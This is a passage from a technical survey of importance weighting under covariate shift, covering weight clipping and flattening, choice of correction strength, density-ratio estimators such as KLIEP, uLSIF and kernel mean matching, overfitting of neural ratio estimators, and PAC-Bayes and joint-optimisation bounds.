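| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 150 | 1.00 |

Clipping at 10 affects only about five of the 150 examples, but it removes 30% of the total weight. A few examples carry much of the weight because they are the only ones from the region that matters. Cortes and colleagues found no benefit from clipping in their two-dimensional experiment with the milder shift. Performance did not change until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then it got worse. They expected clipping to help more when the large weights come from estimation error.

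In that experiment, it did help to sort the examples by weight, divide them into groups and give each example the average weight of its group. Using one group is the same as unweighted training, and using one group per example is the same as exact weighting. When cross-validation was used to choose the number of groups, the error fell faster than with exact weights. Unlike clipping, this averaging preserves the total weight.

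A ceiling does not have to cause permanent bias if it rises with the amount of data. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate the relative weight, cap it just below 1/η, and convert the result back with w = (1 − η) w_η / (1 − η w_η). Their guarantees allow unbounded weights if some moment higher than the second is finite. The cap is important because the conversion is very sensitive near 1/η. With η = 0.1, increasing the relative weight from 9 to 9.5 increases the converted weight from 81 to 171.

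### Choosing how much to correct

The best degree of correction depends on the noise and the misfit, which are usually unknown. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* proposes scoring each candidate exponent with a version of the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models, and keeping the exponent with the lowest score. The score is the fitted model's loss on the training set, weighted by the full density ratio, plus a correction for having fitted the model to those same examples.

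*Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) proposed a more general method, importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies each held-out loss by its weight. It can hold out single examples or larger parts of the training set. The candidates may use any exponent on the weights in training, but the validation losses always get the full weight because the aim is to estimate the test risk. A held-out example is independent of the predictor trained on the rest, so the estimate is unbiased for the risk of a predictor trained on that slightly smaller set. The proof holds for any loss, model or training method, including classification with the 0–1 loss, which earlier methods could not handle.

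Sugiyama and colleagues tested weighted cross-validation on the second pair of normal distributions, which Lu and colleagues later reused to test a method that learns weights and predictor together. They fitted a straight line to 150 noisy values of a curved function, choosing the exponent from 0, 0.1, …, 1, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Ordinary cross-validation led to a mean test error of 0.356. Weighted cross-validation led to 0.077, and the exponent that was best on the test data in each run gave 0.069. Label noise alone accounts for 0.0625, so with weighted cross-validation the error beyond this noise was still about twice that of the best exponent.

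The remaining error is unsurprising because the validation score also has high variance, the problem that flattening is meant to solve. The score uses full weights, so in this experiment each candidate's score rests on the equivalent of about ten test examples. Comparisons between exponents are less noisy than the individual scores because all candidates are scored on the same held-out examples, but one example with a large weight can still determine the result.

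The weighted loss can also be skewed across data sets. Kouw and Loog drew 10,000 data sets from a one-dimensional problem with training standard deviation 0.75 and test standard deviation 1, and used the weighted loss to tune one parameter of a linear classifier. With only two validation examples, the weighted loss was below its average in about twice as many data sets as it was above. Most samples contain no heavily weighted example, so their loss is too low, while the few that contain one have a loss that is far too high. The tuned parameter was typically too high when the loss was too low, and too low when the loss was too high. With 32 examples the skew had nearly vanished, though Kouw and Loog expect problems with more inputs to need more data. They also expect the skew to reverse when the training distribution is the wider one.

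*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces this noise with a control variate, a quantity that varies with the estimate but has a known mean. The average weight is a natural choice because its expectation is 1. If it is 1.3 in a sample, heavily weighted examples are probably over-represented, and one can adjust the estimated risk to compensate. In the paper's experiments, the adjusted score selected better settings than the unadjusted one.

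### Averaging over exponents

An August 2026 proposal, *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, avoids choosing a single exponent. It fits a linear model by least squares for each exponent in 0, 0.1, …, 1, using estimated density ratios, and then averages the 11 predictors with non-negative coefficients a_k that sum to 1. Write f_a for the averaged predictor and f_1 for the fully weighted one. The coefficients minimise

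C(a) = mean of ( f_a(x) − f_1(x) )² + φ · mean of Cov( f_a(x), f_1(x) )

where both means run over the unlabelled test inputs, and the covariance is the estimated one due to noise in the training labels. The first term pulls the average towards full weighting, which has little bias in large samples. The second pulls it away when full weighting is noisy. With φ = 2, C(a) is an approximately unbiased estimate of the excess test error, up to a constant. With φ = log n, the method leans more towards the unweighted fit.

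When the model is misspecified, the excess error approaches that of the best average of the same candidates. When the model is correct and φ grows with n, the coefficients concentrate on exponents near zero. Both results assume bounded weights and density-ratio estimates that become accurate fast enough.

In the simulations, a linear model with six inputs approximated a function with cubic and interaction terms. Under the stronger of two shifts, 200 training examples had an effective sample size of about 18. Averaging with φ = log n was competitive throughout but not always best. Unweighted training did particularly well with small, noisy training sets, and stronger weighting did relatively better as the noise fell.

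A test on real data used US birth records to predict birth weight, with training data from 2016 and test data from 2024. Each of 1,000 repetitions drew a small labelled training set, 1,000 unlabelled test inputs and 1,000 labelled test records for evaluation. The table shows how much each method's mean squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same repetition, in units of 0.01 kg².

| Method | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 150 | n = 200 |
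|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, φ = log n | 1.031 | 0.217 | 0.077 | 0.051 |
| Averaging, φ = 2 | 1.067 | 0.237 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
| Weighted cross-validation | 1.100 | 0.234 | 0.105 | 0.070 |
| Shimodaira's criterion | 1.271 | 0.277 | 0.120 | 0.072 |
| Unweighted | 1.117 | 0.261 | 0.113 | 0.088 |
| Clipped at the 90th percentile | 1.421 | 0.347 | 0.182 | 0.097 |
| Fully weighted | 1.423 | 0.349 | 0.183 | 0.099 |

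Averaging with φ = log n had the smallest gap at every sample size. Full weighting had the largest, and clipping the weights barely reduced it. Shimodaira's criterion did worse than unweighted training until n reached 200, because its choice of exponent was noisy. The practical gain was small. Even at n = 50, averaging beat unweighted training by less than 0.001 kg², while the variance of birth weights is about 0.25 kg².

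## Estimating the density ratio

Most of the results so far take the weights as given. Under covariate shift they usually have to come from two batches of inputs: n training inputs x_i and n_te unlabelled test inputs x′_j. The training labels are no use for this, because p_te(x) / p_tr(x) does not involve them. (Ratios of label proportions need other estimators.)

### Dividing two density estimates

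The obvious method is to estimate p_te and p_tr separately and divide. Kernel density estimation, for example, puts a small bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. But division magnifies errors in the denominator, most of all where the weight is large. Suppose p_te = 0.10 and p_tr = 0.01 at some input, so the weight is 10. If the estimate of p_tr is too low by 0.005, the weight doubles to 20. The same error in p_te only lowers it to 9.5.

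Estimating the two densities separately also solves a harder problem than necessary. A patient record may have hundreds of entries with a complicated joint distribution. But if two hospitals differ only in the ages of their patients, and patients of the same age have similar records at both, the density ratio depends only on age. Separate estimation still requires modeling the rest of the record twice, and the errors of the two models will not cancel.

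In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues compared dividing separate density estimates with estimating the ratio directly. They drew 100 training inputs from a standard normal distribution and 1,000 test inputs from the same distribution with the mean of one coordinate shifted by 1, so the true ratio depends only on that coordinate. As they raised the number of coordinates from 1 to 20, the error from dividing density estimates grew sharply. The direct methods had smaller errors, provided they used a suitable kernel width.

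### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching picks weights that make the training inputs resemble the test inputs as a group. Take a similarity kernel K(x, z), as in kernel ridge regression, and any reference point z. The test inputs have some average similarity to z, and so do the weighted training inputs. If the two averages agree at every z, and the kernel is rich enough (the Gaussian kernel is), then the weighted training distribution equals the test distribution and the weights are the density ratio. The problem is therefore to

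minimise ‖ E_te[ K(x, ·) ] − E_tr[ w(x) K(x, ·) ] ‖²

subject to w(x) ≥ 0 and E_tr[ w(x) ] = 1

For samples, as Lu and colleagues set out, this becomes a quadratic programme in the n weights:

minimise ½ Σ_i Σ_k w_i w_k K(x_i, x_k) − Σ_i κ_i w_i

subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B and | (1/n) Σ_i w_i − 1 | ≤ ε

where κ_i = (n/n_te) Σ_j K(x_i, x′_j). The κ term favours training inputs that lie close to many test inputs. The double sum makes it costly to give large weights to several training inputs that are close to each other, since they would represent the same test inputs more than once. The limits B and ε keep single weights from growing too large and allow the average weight to miss 1 slightly.

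The result is a list of n numbers rather than a function of x, so it can't be scored directly on held-out inputs, which makes the kernel width hard to choose. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, point out that judging the weights by the predictor they produce doesn't help either, because ordinary cross-validation is biased under covariate shift and importance-weighted cross-validation needs the weights first. A bad width can leave the shift entirely uncorrected. With a very narrow kernel, for instance, every input counts as unlike every other, the κ_i are close to zero, and the solution is equal weights.

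### A classifier that separates the two samples

Another approach is to pool the two batches, label each input "training" or "test", and train a classifier to tell them apart. Near a point x, the pool contains test and training inputs in the proportion n_te p_te(x) to n p_tr(x). If P(x) is the probability that a pooled input at x came from the test batch, then

w(x) = (n / n_te) · P(x) / (1 − P(x))

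If there are twice as many training inputs as test inputs and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8, the odds are 4 and the weight is 8.

The usual choice is logistic regression, which models the log odds as a linear function of the inputs. This form is exactly right when the two distributions are normal with the same variance. If their variances differ, the model also needs a squared term.

The formula requires accurate probabilities, not just correct classifications. With batches of equal size, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and 0.999 gives a weight of 999, yet both probabilities lead to the same classification and differ very little in loss.

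### KLIEP

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, models the ratio itself. The model is a sum of non-negative basis functions,

g(x) = Σ_l α_l ψ_l(x)

Multiplying by the training density gives an estimate of the test density, g(x) p_tr(x). KLIEP makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true test density to this estimate as small as possible:

KL = E_te[ log( p_te(x) / p_tr(x) ) ] − E_te[ log g(x) ]

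Only the second term depends on α, and its expectation needs only test inputs. The training inputs come in through the requirement that g(x) p_tr(x) must integrate to 1. The problem for samples is to

maximise (1/n_te) Σ_j log g(x′_j)

subject to (1/n) Σ_i g(x_i) = 1 and α_l ≥ 0 for every l

Without the first constraint, the objective could be increased without limit by multiplying g by larger and larger constants. The problem is convex, so every local optimum is a global optimum. Most of the α_l are usually zero in the solution.

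Sugiyama and colleagues use Gaussian kernels centred on test inputs, because the ratio is large where test inputs are common and training inputs rare, and approximating a function takes more basis functions where it is large. They choose the kernel width by cross-validation, fitting g without some of the test inputs and then averaging log g over those inputs. Only the test inputs need splitting, which is convenient when labelled training examples are few and unlabelled test inputs plentiful. Assuming that the true ratio lies between two positive constants, they prove convergence at a rate of n^(−1/2) for a fixed set of basis functions and at a slightly slower rate for kernels centred on the data.

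A common variant models log w instead, which keeps the weights positive. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) notes that this variant closely resembles the Donsker–Varadhan formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The variant fits a function u(x), which models the log-ratio up to a constant, by maximising the mean of u over test inputs minus the logarithm of the mean of exp(u) over training inputs. The maximum estimates how far apart the two distributions are.

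### Least squares

Least-squares importance fitting, or LSIF, starts from the average squared error of the ratio over training inputs:

½ E_tr[ (g − w)² ] = ½ E_tr[ g² ] − E_tr[ g w ] + ½ E_tr[ w² ]

This seems to require the unknown w. But the last term does not depend on g, and in the middle term the training density cancels the denominator of w, so E_tr[ g w ] = E_te[ g ]. What remains is

J(g) = ½ E_tr[ g² ] − E_te[ g ]

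Both terms are averages over inputs that are available. With g(x) = Σ_l β_l ψ_l(x), the sample version is ½ βᵀHβ − hᵀβ, where H holds the averages of ψ_l(x)ψ_k(x) over training inputs and h holds the averages of ψ_l(x) over test inputs. LSIF solves

minimise ½ βᵀHβ − hᵀβ + λ Σ_l β_l subject to β_l ≥ 0

The unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops the sign constraint and changes the penalty to (λ/2) Σ_l β_l², because the linear penalty would no longer restrain coefficients that can be negative. Setting the derivative to zero gives

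β = (H + λI)⁻¹ h

after which any negative coefficients become zero. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, also derived a formula for the leave-one-out cross-validation score, so choosing the kernel width and λ does not require refitting the model for every omitted point.

For example, suppose inputs fall into three bins and each ψ_l is 1 in its own bin and 0 elsewhere. Then H is diagonal, with the bins' shares of the training data as its entries, and h holds their shares of the test data. Without the penalty, each weight would be the bin's test share divided by its training share. The penalty adds λ to the denominator.

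| Bin | Training share | Test share | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Without a penalty, the weights are exact. With λ = 0.1, the first weight shrinks by a seventh and the third by half, because λ equals the third bin's training share. The average weight falls to 0.65. Dividing the weights by 0.65 brings the average back to 1 but doesn't restore their original proportions, so the predictor is trained for test shares of 0.27, 0.35 and 0.39. The penalty acts much like flattening and clipping known weights, except that here the shrinkage is a side effect of estimation. LSIF's linear penalty instead shrinks the smallest weight most in relative terms, giving weights of 0.17, 0.67 and 4 at λ = 0.1.

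Fitting the relative weight w_η instead changes only H, which is now computed for the mixture of the two densities. It equals η times the average of ψ_l ψ_k over test inputs plus (1 − η) times the average over training inputs. In the three bins, η = 0.1 and λ = 0 give weights of 0.36, 1 and 3.57.

### What each objective penalises

KLIEP, least squares and logistic regression all give the exact weights in the three-bin example if there is no penalty. They differ when the model cannot represent the true ratio. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, describe them as members of one family. Take any convex function F with derivative F′. The Bregman divergence from w to g is the gap between F(w) and the tangent to F at g:

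E_tr[ F(w) − F(g) − F′(g)(w − g) ]

The gap is never negative, and for a strictly convex F it is zero only where g = w. Dropping the constant and replacing E_tr[ F′(g) w ] with E_te[ F′(g) ], the same step as in LSIF, leaves

E_tr[ g F′(g) − F(g) ] − E_te[ F′(g) ]

| Method | F(g) | What it minimises | F″(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF, uLSIF | g²/2 | ½ E_tr[g²] − E_te[g] | 1 |
| KLIEP | g log g − g | E_tr[g] − E_te[log g] | 1/g |
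| Logistic classifier | g log g − (1 + g) log(1 + g) | E_tr[log(1 + g)] − E_te[log(g/(1 + g))] | 1/(g(1 + g)) |

In KLIEP, the constraint fixes the first term at 1. Kernel mean matching is related to the least-squares objective in the first row. If g can be any function in the kernel's class and there is no penalty, setting the objective's derivative to zero gives the matching condition, E_tr[ g(x) K(x, ·) ] = E_te[ K(x, ·) ].

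A small error e in estimating a true weight w adds about ½ F″(w) e² to the loss, so the second derivative F″ determines how heavily the error is penalized. Squared error penalizes an error of 0.1 equally at every weight. KLIEP penalizes it 15 times as much at a weight of 1/3 as at a weight of 5, and the logistic objective penalizes it about 68 times as much.

For example, suppose the model for the three bins must be a straight line in the bin number. The table gives the best line under each objective with unlimited data.

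| Objective | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio | 0.33 | 1 | 5 |
| Least squares | 0.11 | 1.89 | 3.67 |
| KLIEP | 0.30 | 1.70 | 3.09 |
| Logistic | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.79 |

Least squares comes closest to the largest weight, but its estimate of the smallest is only a third of the true value. The logistic objective is more accurate for the smallest weight and less accurate for the largest. One argument for using least squares in weighted training is that wrong weights cause an error of E_tr[ (w − g) ℓ ] in the risk, which depends on absolute errors in the weights. However, large values of g strongly influence the average of g², so the least-squares objective is noisier when the weights have heavy tails. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori also used the framework to derive a more robust estimator from another member of the family, the power divergence.

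### Comparisons of the estimators

Sugiyama and colleagues also compared predictors trained with estimated weights on nine regression and classification data sets with 7 to 21 inputs. Each run used 100 training examples and 500 test inputs. They selected the test inputs so that small values of one input were rarer in the test set. They repeated each experiment 100 times and divided the test errors by the average error of unweighted training.

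| Weights | Average error | Range over data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KLIEP, width by cross-validation | 0.94 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Two kernel density estimates, divided | 1.07 | 0.87–1.22 |
| Logistic regression, width by cross-validation | 1.06 | 0.92–1.30 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.01 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.86–1.12 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 1 | 1.20 | 0.87–1.95 |

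Dividing density estimates was worse on average than ignoring the shift. Kernel mean matching with the narrowest kernel performed almost the same as unweighted training, as expected when the weights are nearly equal. With the widest kernel, it nearly doubled the error on one data set. KLIEP was the only method that beat unweighted training on all nine data sets, but it reduced the error by only 6% on average. On one data set with 20 inputs, its error was 0.99 times that of unweighted training, compared with 0.87 for the divided density estimates. KLIEP's inventors ran these comparisons, using very small training sets.

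The study predates uLSIF. Kanamori and colleagues reported that uLSIF was comparable in accuracy to the best existing method and required less computation. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) used uLSIF to reweight biased data from private employment agencies for Japanese labour statistics. It chose uLSIF for its speed and reliability, and described the constrained LSIF as numerically unstable.

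A more recent comparison mostly shows the importance of tuning. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, trained a neural network with the least-squares objective, constraining the average weight to be 1 and the weighted training averages of selected inputs to match their test averages. They used data from a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, training on early months and testing on late ones, and US census data on income, training on one state and testing on another. On four of the five pairs of states, weighting with the network reduced the test error by 1.4% to 5.9% relative to unweighted training. On the fifth, with training on Florida and testing on Alaska, it raised the error by 1.9% to 5.9%, depending on the constraints.

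The network came within 2% of KLIEP and uLSIF or beat them on five of six data splits, taking the best of its three variants on each split. But this is weak evidence about KLIEP and uLSIF, because both ran with a default kernel width and produced almost constant weights. Their effective sample size was about 97% of the training set, so using them amounted to unweighted training. The classifier's weights had an effective sample size of 9% to 28% of the training set, which made it a stronger competitor, though the network still beat it on five splits. By contrast, *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) searched over three numbers of basis functions, four kernel widths and four penalties for uLSIF, which is closer to how uLSIF's inventors meant people to use it.

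### Distributions that are far apart

All the direct estimators learn from regions where the two samples overlap. When the samples barely overlap, a classifier can be almost perfect and still give very poor weights. For two unit-variance normal distributions with means d apart, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is d²/2 nats (natural-logarithm units). At d = 6.3, the divergence is about 20 nats and the best classifier is right 99.9% of the time. With 1,000 inputs from each distribution, only one or two of the 2,000 fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

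At a typical training input, the true log-ratio is then about −20. If a classifier estimates it as −10, its loss there is only 0.00005 higher, but the resulting weight is 22,000 times too large. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows the same effect for two normal distributions in ten dimensions that differ in width. As the widths move apart, the logistic loss becomes flatter around its optimum, so bad parameter values have almost the same loss as good ones.

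*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this the density-chasm problem. In its experiments, classifiers typically worked well when the gap was below about 20 nats and were often severely inaccurate when it was much larger. More data helped very little. In a one-dimensional problem where the model had the correct form, increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

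The paper's remedy is to put K intermediate distributions p_1, …, p_K between the two and multiply the ratios of neighbours:

p_te / p_tr = (p_te / p_1) · (p_1 / p_2) · … · (p_K / p_tr)

Each classifier needs only samples, so the intermediate densities can remain unknown. Adding a scaled test input to a scaled training input produces a sample, and gradually changing the proportions produces the sequence of intermediate distributions. If six steps cover the distance of 6.3, neighbouring distributions are about 1.05 apart, and the best classifier for each pair is right only 70% of the time, so it makes many informative mistakes.

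Telescoping has a weakness similar to the original problem. Computing the weight of a training input requires evaluating every factor at that input, including the ratio of p_te to p_1. But the classifier for that factor was trained only on inputs from the test end of the chain, so its estimate depends on how well it extrapolates. Errors in the logarithms of the factors also add up. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) trains a single classifier to distinguish all the distributions at once, using inputs from the whole range. The weight is then the probability of the test class divided by that of the training class, adjusted for sample sizes. Other methods follow a continuous path between the distributions, or apply the same invertible map to both sets of inputs. Such a map leaves the ratio unchanged because it multiplies both densities by the same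 factor.

For importance weighting, though, these methods mostly help when the distributions are too far apart for the weights to be of much use. At 20 nats, the mean squared weight for the two normal distributions is exp(40), so even the exact ratio would leave an effective sample size of practically zero. Weighted training with 1,000 examples already breaks down at d = 3, which is only 4.5 nats. Better ratio estimates are more valuable for tasks that need the ratio itself, such as measuring how far apart two distributions are.

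### Overfitting by flexible networks

A neural network can represent more complicated ratios than a fixed set of basis functions, but it can also achieve a low objective value without approximating the ratio. The sample version of the least-squares objective is half the average of g² over training inputs minus the average of g over test inputs. A network that outputs 0 at every training input and 1,000 at every test input scores −1,000, while the exact ratio in the three-bin example scores −1.43. The network can lower its score without limit by raising its output at the test inputs, as long as no training input is so close that the output there rises too.

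*Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this train-loss hacking and suggests that it causes the serious overfitting seen in LSIF with neural networks. *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) points out that the Kullback–Leibler objective has no lower limit either. The logistic loss cannot fall below zero, but a network that separates the samples perfectly still drives the weights towards zero at training inputs and towards infinity at test inputs.

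The non-negative correction uses a fact about the true densities. If no weight exceeds some bound, and C is at most 1 divided by that bound, then p_tr(x) − C p_te(x) is never negative. Hence E_tr[g²] − C E_te[g²] cannot be negative for any g. In a sample it can be, and a negative value is a sign of overfitting. The corrected objective for least squares replaces negative values with zero:

max( 0, ½ mean_tr[g²] − ½ C mean_te[g²] ) + mean_te[ ½ C g² − g ]

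where mean_tr and mean_te are averages over the two samples. When the first part is positive, the two terms in C cancel and the objective is the original one. The second part can never fall below −1/(2C), so the score now has a floor.

The correction requires the user to supply an upper bound on the weights. If C is too large, the correction can interfere with a correct ratio. If C is very small, the floor is so low that the correction does little. Even with a good C, a very flexible network could reach the floor by outputting 1/C at every test input and 0 at every training input, so early stopping and limits on the network's size are still useful.

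Enabe and Provasi's tests show that overfitting can be hard to notice. They trained a small network on 10,000 inputs from N(0, 1) and 10,000 from N(0.5, 1), a mild shift with a known ratio. The root-mean-square error of the weights rose from about 0.065 after 200 steps to 0.127 after 2,000, when it was about a quarter of the standard deviation of the true weights. Yet the average weight, the weighted mean and the weighted mean square of the inputs all matched their true values to within sampling error. Imposing the constraints on these averages during training reduced the final error to 0.080, even though the unconstrained network already satisfied them approximately.

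With larger shifts, the network instead underestimated the largest weights, and its mean squared weight was 26% to 87% too low. For a shift of 2, the estimated weights implied an effective sample size of 4.3% of the training set, while the true figure was 1.8%. An effective sample size computed from estimated weights can therefore be misleadingly high when the largest weights are underestimated.

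### Unbounded ratios

A kernel estimator with a bounded kernel, such as the Gaussian, can't exactly represent a ratio that has no upper limit, because every function in the kernel's class is bounded. For training inputs from N(0, 1) and test inputs from N(2, 1), the true weight is exp(2x − 2), which keeps growing with x, but a sum of Gaussian kernels centred on test inputs falls towards zero beyond the largest test input. A classifier's odds can be arbitrarily large, but according to Liu and colleagues, the theory for classifiers usually assumes that the ratio has a particular parametric form.

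Their own March 2026 results concern the method that estimates a relative weight, caps it and converts it back. The relative weight must belong to the kernel's function class. A number s, at least 1/2, describes how smooth it is. Given N unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the root-mean-square error of the relative weight falls at the rate

N^(−s/(2s+1))

which is the best possible. For the ordinary weight, they assume that E_tr[w^k] is finite for some k above 2, and obtain

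N^(−(1 − 4/k) s/(2s+1))

The factor 1 − 4/k comes from converting back, and it slows the rate. It is positive only if k is above 4, so for weights whose fourth moment is infinite the theorem still holds but its bound does not shrink. In this theory, ridge-type estimators such as uLSIF benefit from smoothness only up to s = 1. With s = 1 and k = 8, the rate is N^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. If every moment is finite, the rate comes arbitrarily close to N^(−1/3), at which halving the error takes 8 times as much data. Every moment can be finite even when the ratio is unbounded. This happens, for example, when training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the test density is −log x, which makes the weight go to infinity at 0.

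Liu and colleagues then use the estimated weights in kernel regression. They assume that every moment of the weights is finite, the true regression function belongs to the kernel's class and the label noise has light tails. Weighted regression on n labelled examples then comes arbitrarily close to the best possible rate if N is at least of order n^(1 + 1/(2s)). At s = 1/2, the exponent is 2, so 1,000 labelled examples need about a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution. At s = 1, they need about 32,000. These figures ignore constants, which the theory does not guarantee to be small. With fewer unlabelled inputs, the result holds only for regression functions within a limited range of smoothness. All of these results assume that the inputs lie in a compact space, which strictly speaking excludes normal distributions.

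Liu and colleagues describe two other recent theories that make different assumptions. One, from 2024, fits a capped ratio with neural networks and raises the cap as the sample grows. The other, from 2026, estimates the logarithm of the ratio but requires the ratio to stay above some positive constant. That condition rules out many ordinary cases, since the ratio approaches zero wherever training inputs are much more common than test inputs.

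### Guarantees with estimated weights

Rates describe how fast errors shrink, but they don't put a number on the risk of a particular predictor. The work by Enabe and Provasi does, using PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to predictors drawn at random from a distribution. One fixes a distribution π over predictors before seeing the data and chooses another, ρ, afterwards. The bound charges for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Write R_g(ρ) for the average weighted risk of predictors drawn from ρ, with estimated weights g, and R̂_g(ρ) for its value on n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

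R_g(ρ) ≤ R̂_g(ρ) + √( ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2 ) / (2n − 1) )

The bound requires the weighted loss to lie between 0 and 1 and the n examples to be independent of the data that produced g. If the loss is the 0–1 loss and the weights go up to 5, one divides the weighted loss by 5 and then multiplies the bound by 5. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 10, the square-root term is 0.035, or 0.17 after rescaling.

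The inequality applies to the risk under the estimated weights. To get the test risk, one must add E_tr[ (w − g) ℓ ], averaged over ρ. For losses of at most 1, this term is no larger than the average absolute error of the weights, but computing that error requires the true weights. In the three-bin example with λ = 0.1, the error is 0.35, twice the statistical term above.

A second version of the bound holds at once for all sample sizes above a minimum, so one can monitor it during data collection and stop when it is low enough. Enabe and Provasi describe the resulting increase in the bound as growing like √(log log n), but the additional terms in their theorem grow like log n inside the square root. The second bound is only modestly larger in practice because the first already contains ln n. In the example, with a minimum of 100 examples and sample sizes grouped by doubling, the rescaled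 term rises from 0.17 to 0.22.

On the bank and census data, Enabe and Provasi used a tighter variant of the fixed-sample bound, with weights capped at 5 and δ = 0.05. It should have held in at least 95% of runs, but the median over the six data splits was 70%. It held in every run on the three splits where label proportions barely changed. On the other three, where the proportion of positive labels changed by 0.06, 0.14 and 0.42, it held in 40%, 30% and 0% of runs. The largest change was in the bank data, where the share of customers who subscribed rose from 8.7% to 50.6%. The version for all sample sizes had a median of 100%, but on the bank data it held in only 2.5% of the combinations of run and sample size.

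Enabe and Provasi attribute the failures to a change in p(y | x), which weights based on inputs alone cannot correct. This is plausible, particularly for the bank, but the proportions of labels can also change under pure covariate shift, and six splits is a small sample. The cap of 5 and errors in the network's weights could also have made the weighted risk too low. The bound does not account for any of these problems, and checking it against the test risk requires labelled test data.

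## Minimising one bound over the weights and the predictor

The methods so far estimate the weights first and then train a predictor with them. Lu and colleagues point out that errors in the estimated weights pass directly into the predictor. uLSIF counts an error of 1 in a weight equally at every training input, but the effect of that error on the weighted loss depends on the loss at that input. If a bin holds a tenth of the training data, an error of 1 in its weight changes the weighted loss by 0.1 when the loss in the bin is 1, but by only 0.001 when it is 0.01.

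Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, argued that estimating the weights first and then training the classifier cannot in general find the best combination of the two. They optimised both together, using a single objective that adds the classifier's weighted loss to the logistic loss for distinguishing training inputs from test inputs. For some choices of loss, the combined problem is convex.

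Zhang, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, start from an upper bound on the test risk instead. They appeal to Vladimir Vapnik's principle that, when data are limited, one should not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step. Estimating the density ratio is a more general problem because the same ratio would serve any loss and any model.

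### The bound

Let g(x) be any candidate weight, and suppose the loss ℓ lies between 0 and m. Under covariate shift, the test risk is E_tr[wℓ]. Writing w as g plus an error gives

R(f) = E_tr[ gℓ ] + E_tr[ (w − g)ℓ ]

For any two numbers, (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², because the difference between the two sides is (a − b)². Hence

½ R(f)² ≤ ( E_tr[ gℓ ] )² + ( E_tr[ (w − g)ℓ ] )²

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the last term:

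( E_tr[ (w − g)ℓ ] )² ≤ E_tr[ ℓ² ] · E_tr[ (w − g)² ] ≤ m² E_tr[ (g − w)² ]

Together these give the bound

½ R(f)² ≤ J(f, g) = ( E_tr[ gℓ ] )² + m² E_tr[ (g − w)² ]

Up to a constant, the ratio error E_tr[(g − w)²] is twice the LSIF objective, which needs only training and test inputs.

For classification errors, m = 1. If g is non-negative, any larger loss, such as the hinge loss or the squared loss, can replace the 0–1 loss in the weighted term without breaking the bound. Zhang and colleagues also use cross-entropy, which strictly should be divided by log 2 because a wrong prediction can have a cross-entropy as low as 0.69, below its 0–1 loss of 1.

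The squared loss has no upper limit, so for regression they define the test risk with Tukey's bisquare loss. It resembles a scaled squared loss for small errors and levels off at 1 for large ones. The ordinary squared loss is never smaller than the bisquare loss, so they can still train with it.

### The alternating algorithm

uLSIF followed by weighted training minimises the ratio error over g, then the weighted loss over f with g fixed. It therefore minimises the two parts of J in sequence and generally misses the joint minimum. The one-step algorithm goes back and forth between them. With g(x) = Σ_l β_l ψ_l(x), one round works as follows.

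1. Compute the loss ℓ_i of the current predictor on every training example.
2. Let q be the vector of averages of ℓ_i ψ_l(x_i), and set β = (H + qqᵀ/m² + (λ/m²)I)⁻¹ h, where H and h are the same averages as in uLSIF.
3. Set any negative coefficients to zero.
4. Train the predictor on the weighted loss with weights g(x_i).

Without the term qqᵀ/m², the second step would be uLSIF. The fourth step is ordinary weighted training, because minimising the square of a non-negative quantity also minimises the quantity. For neural networks, gradient steps replace the exact solutions.

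### What the learned weights estimate

Fix the predictor and write L(x) for its expected loss at x. If g can be any function and data are unlimited, setting the derivative of J with respect to g(x) to zero gives

E_tr[ gL ] · L(x) + m² ( g(x) − w(x) ) = 0

Multiplying by L(x) and averaging determines E_tr[gL], and the solution is

g(x) = w(x) − L(x) · R(f) / ( m² + E_tr[ L² ] )

The learned weight is the true ratio minus a multiple of the expected loss. Where this would be negative, the weight is zero, which slightly changes the multiple elsewhere. The method therefore gives hard examples less weight than the true ratio would, whether the difficulty comes from noisy labels or a poor model fit. It does not use the predictor's losses to make the weights more accurate where the loss is large.

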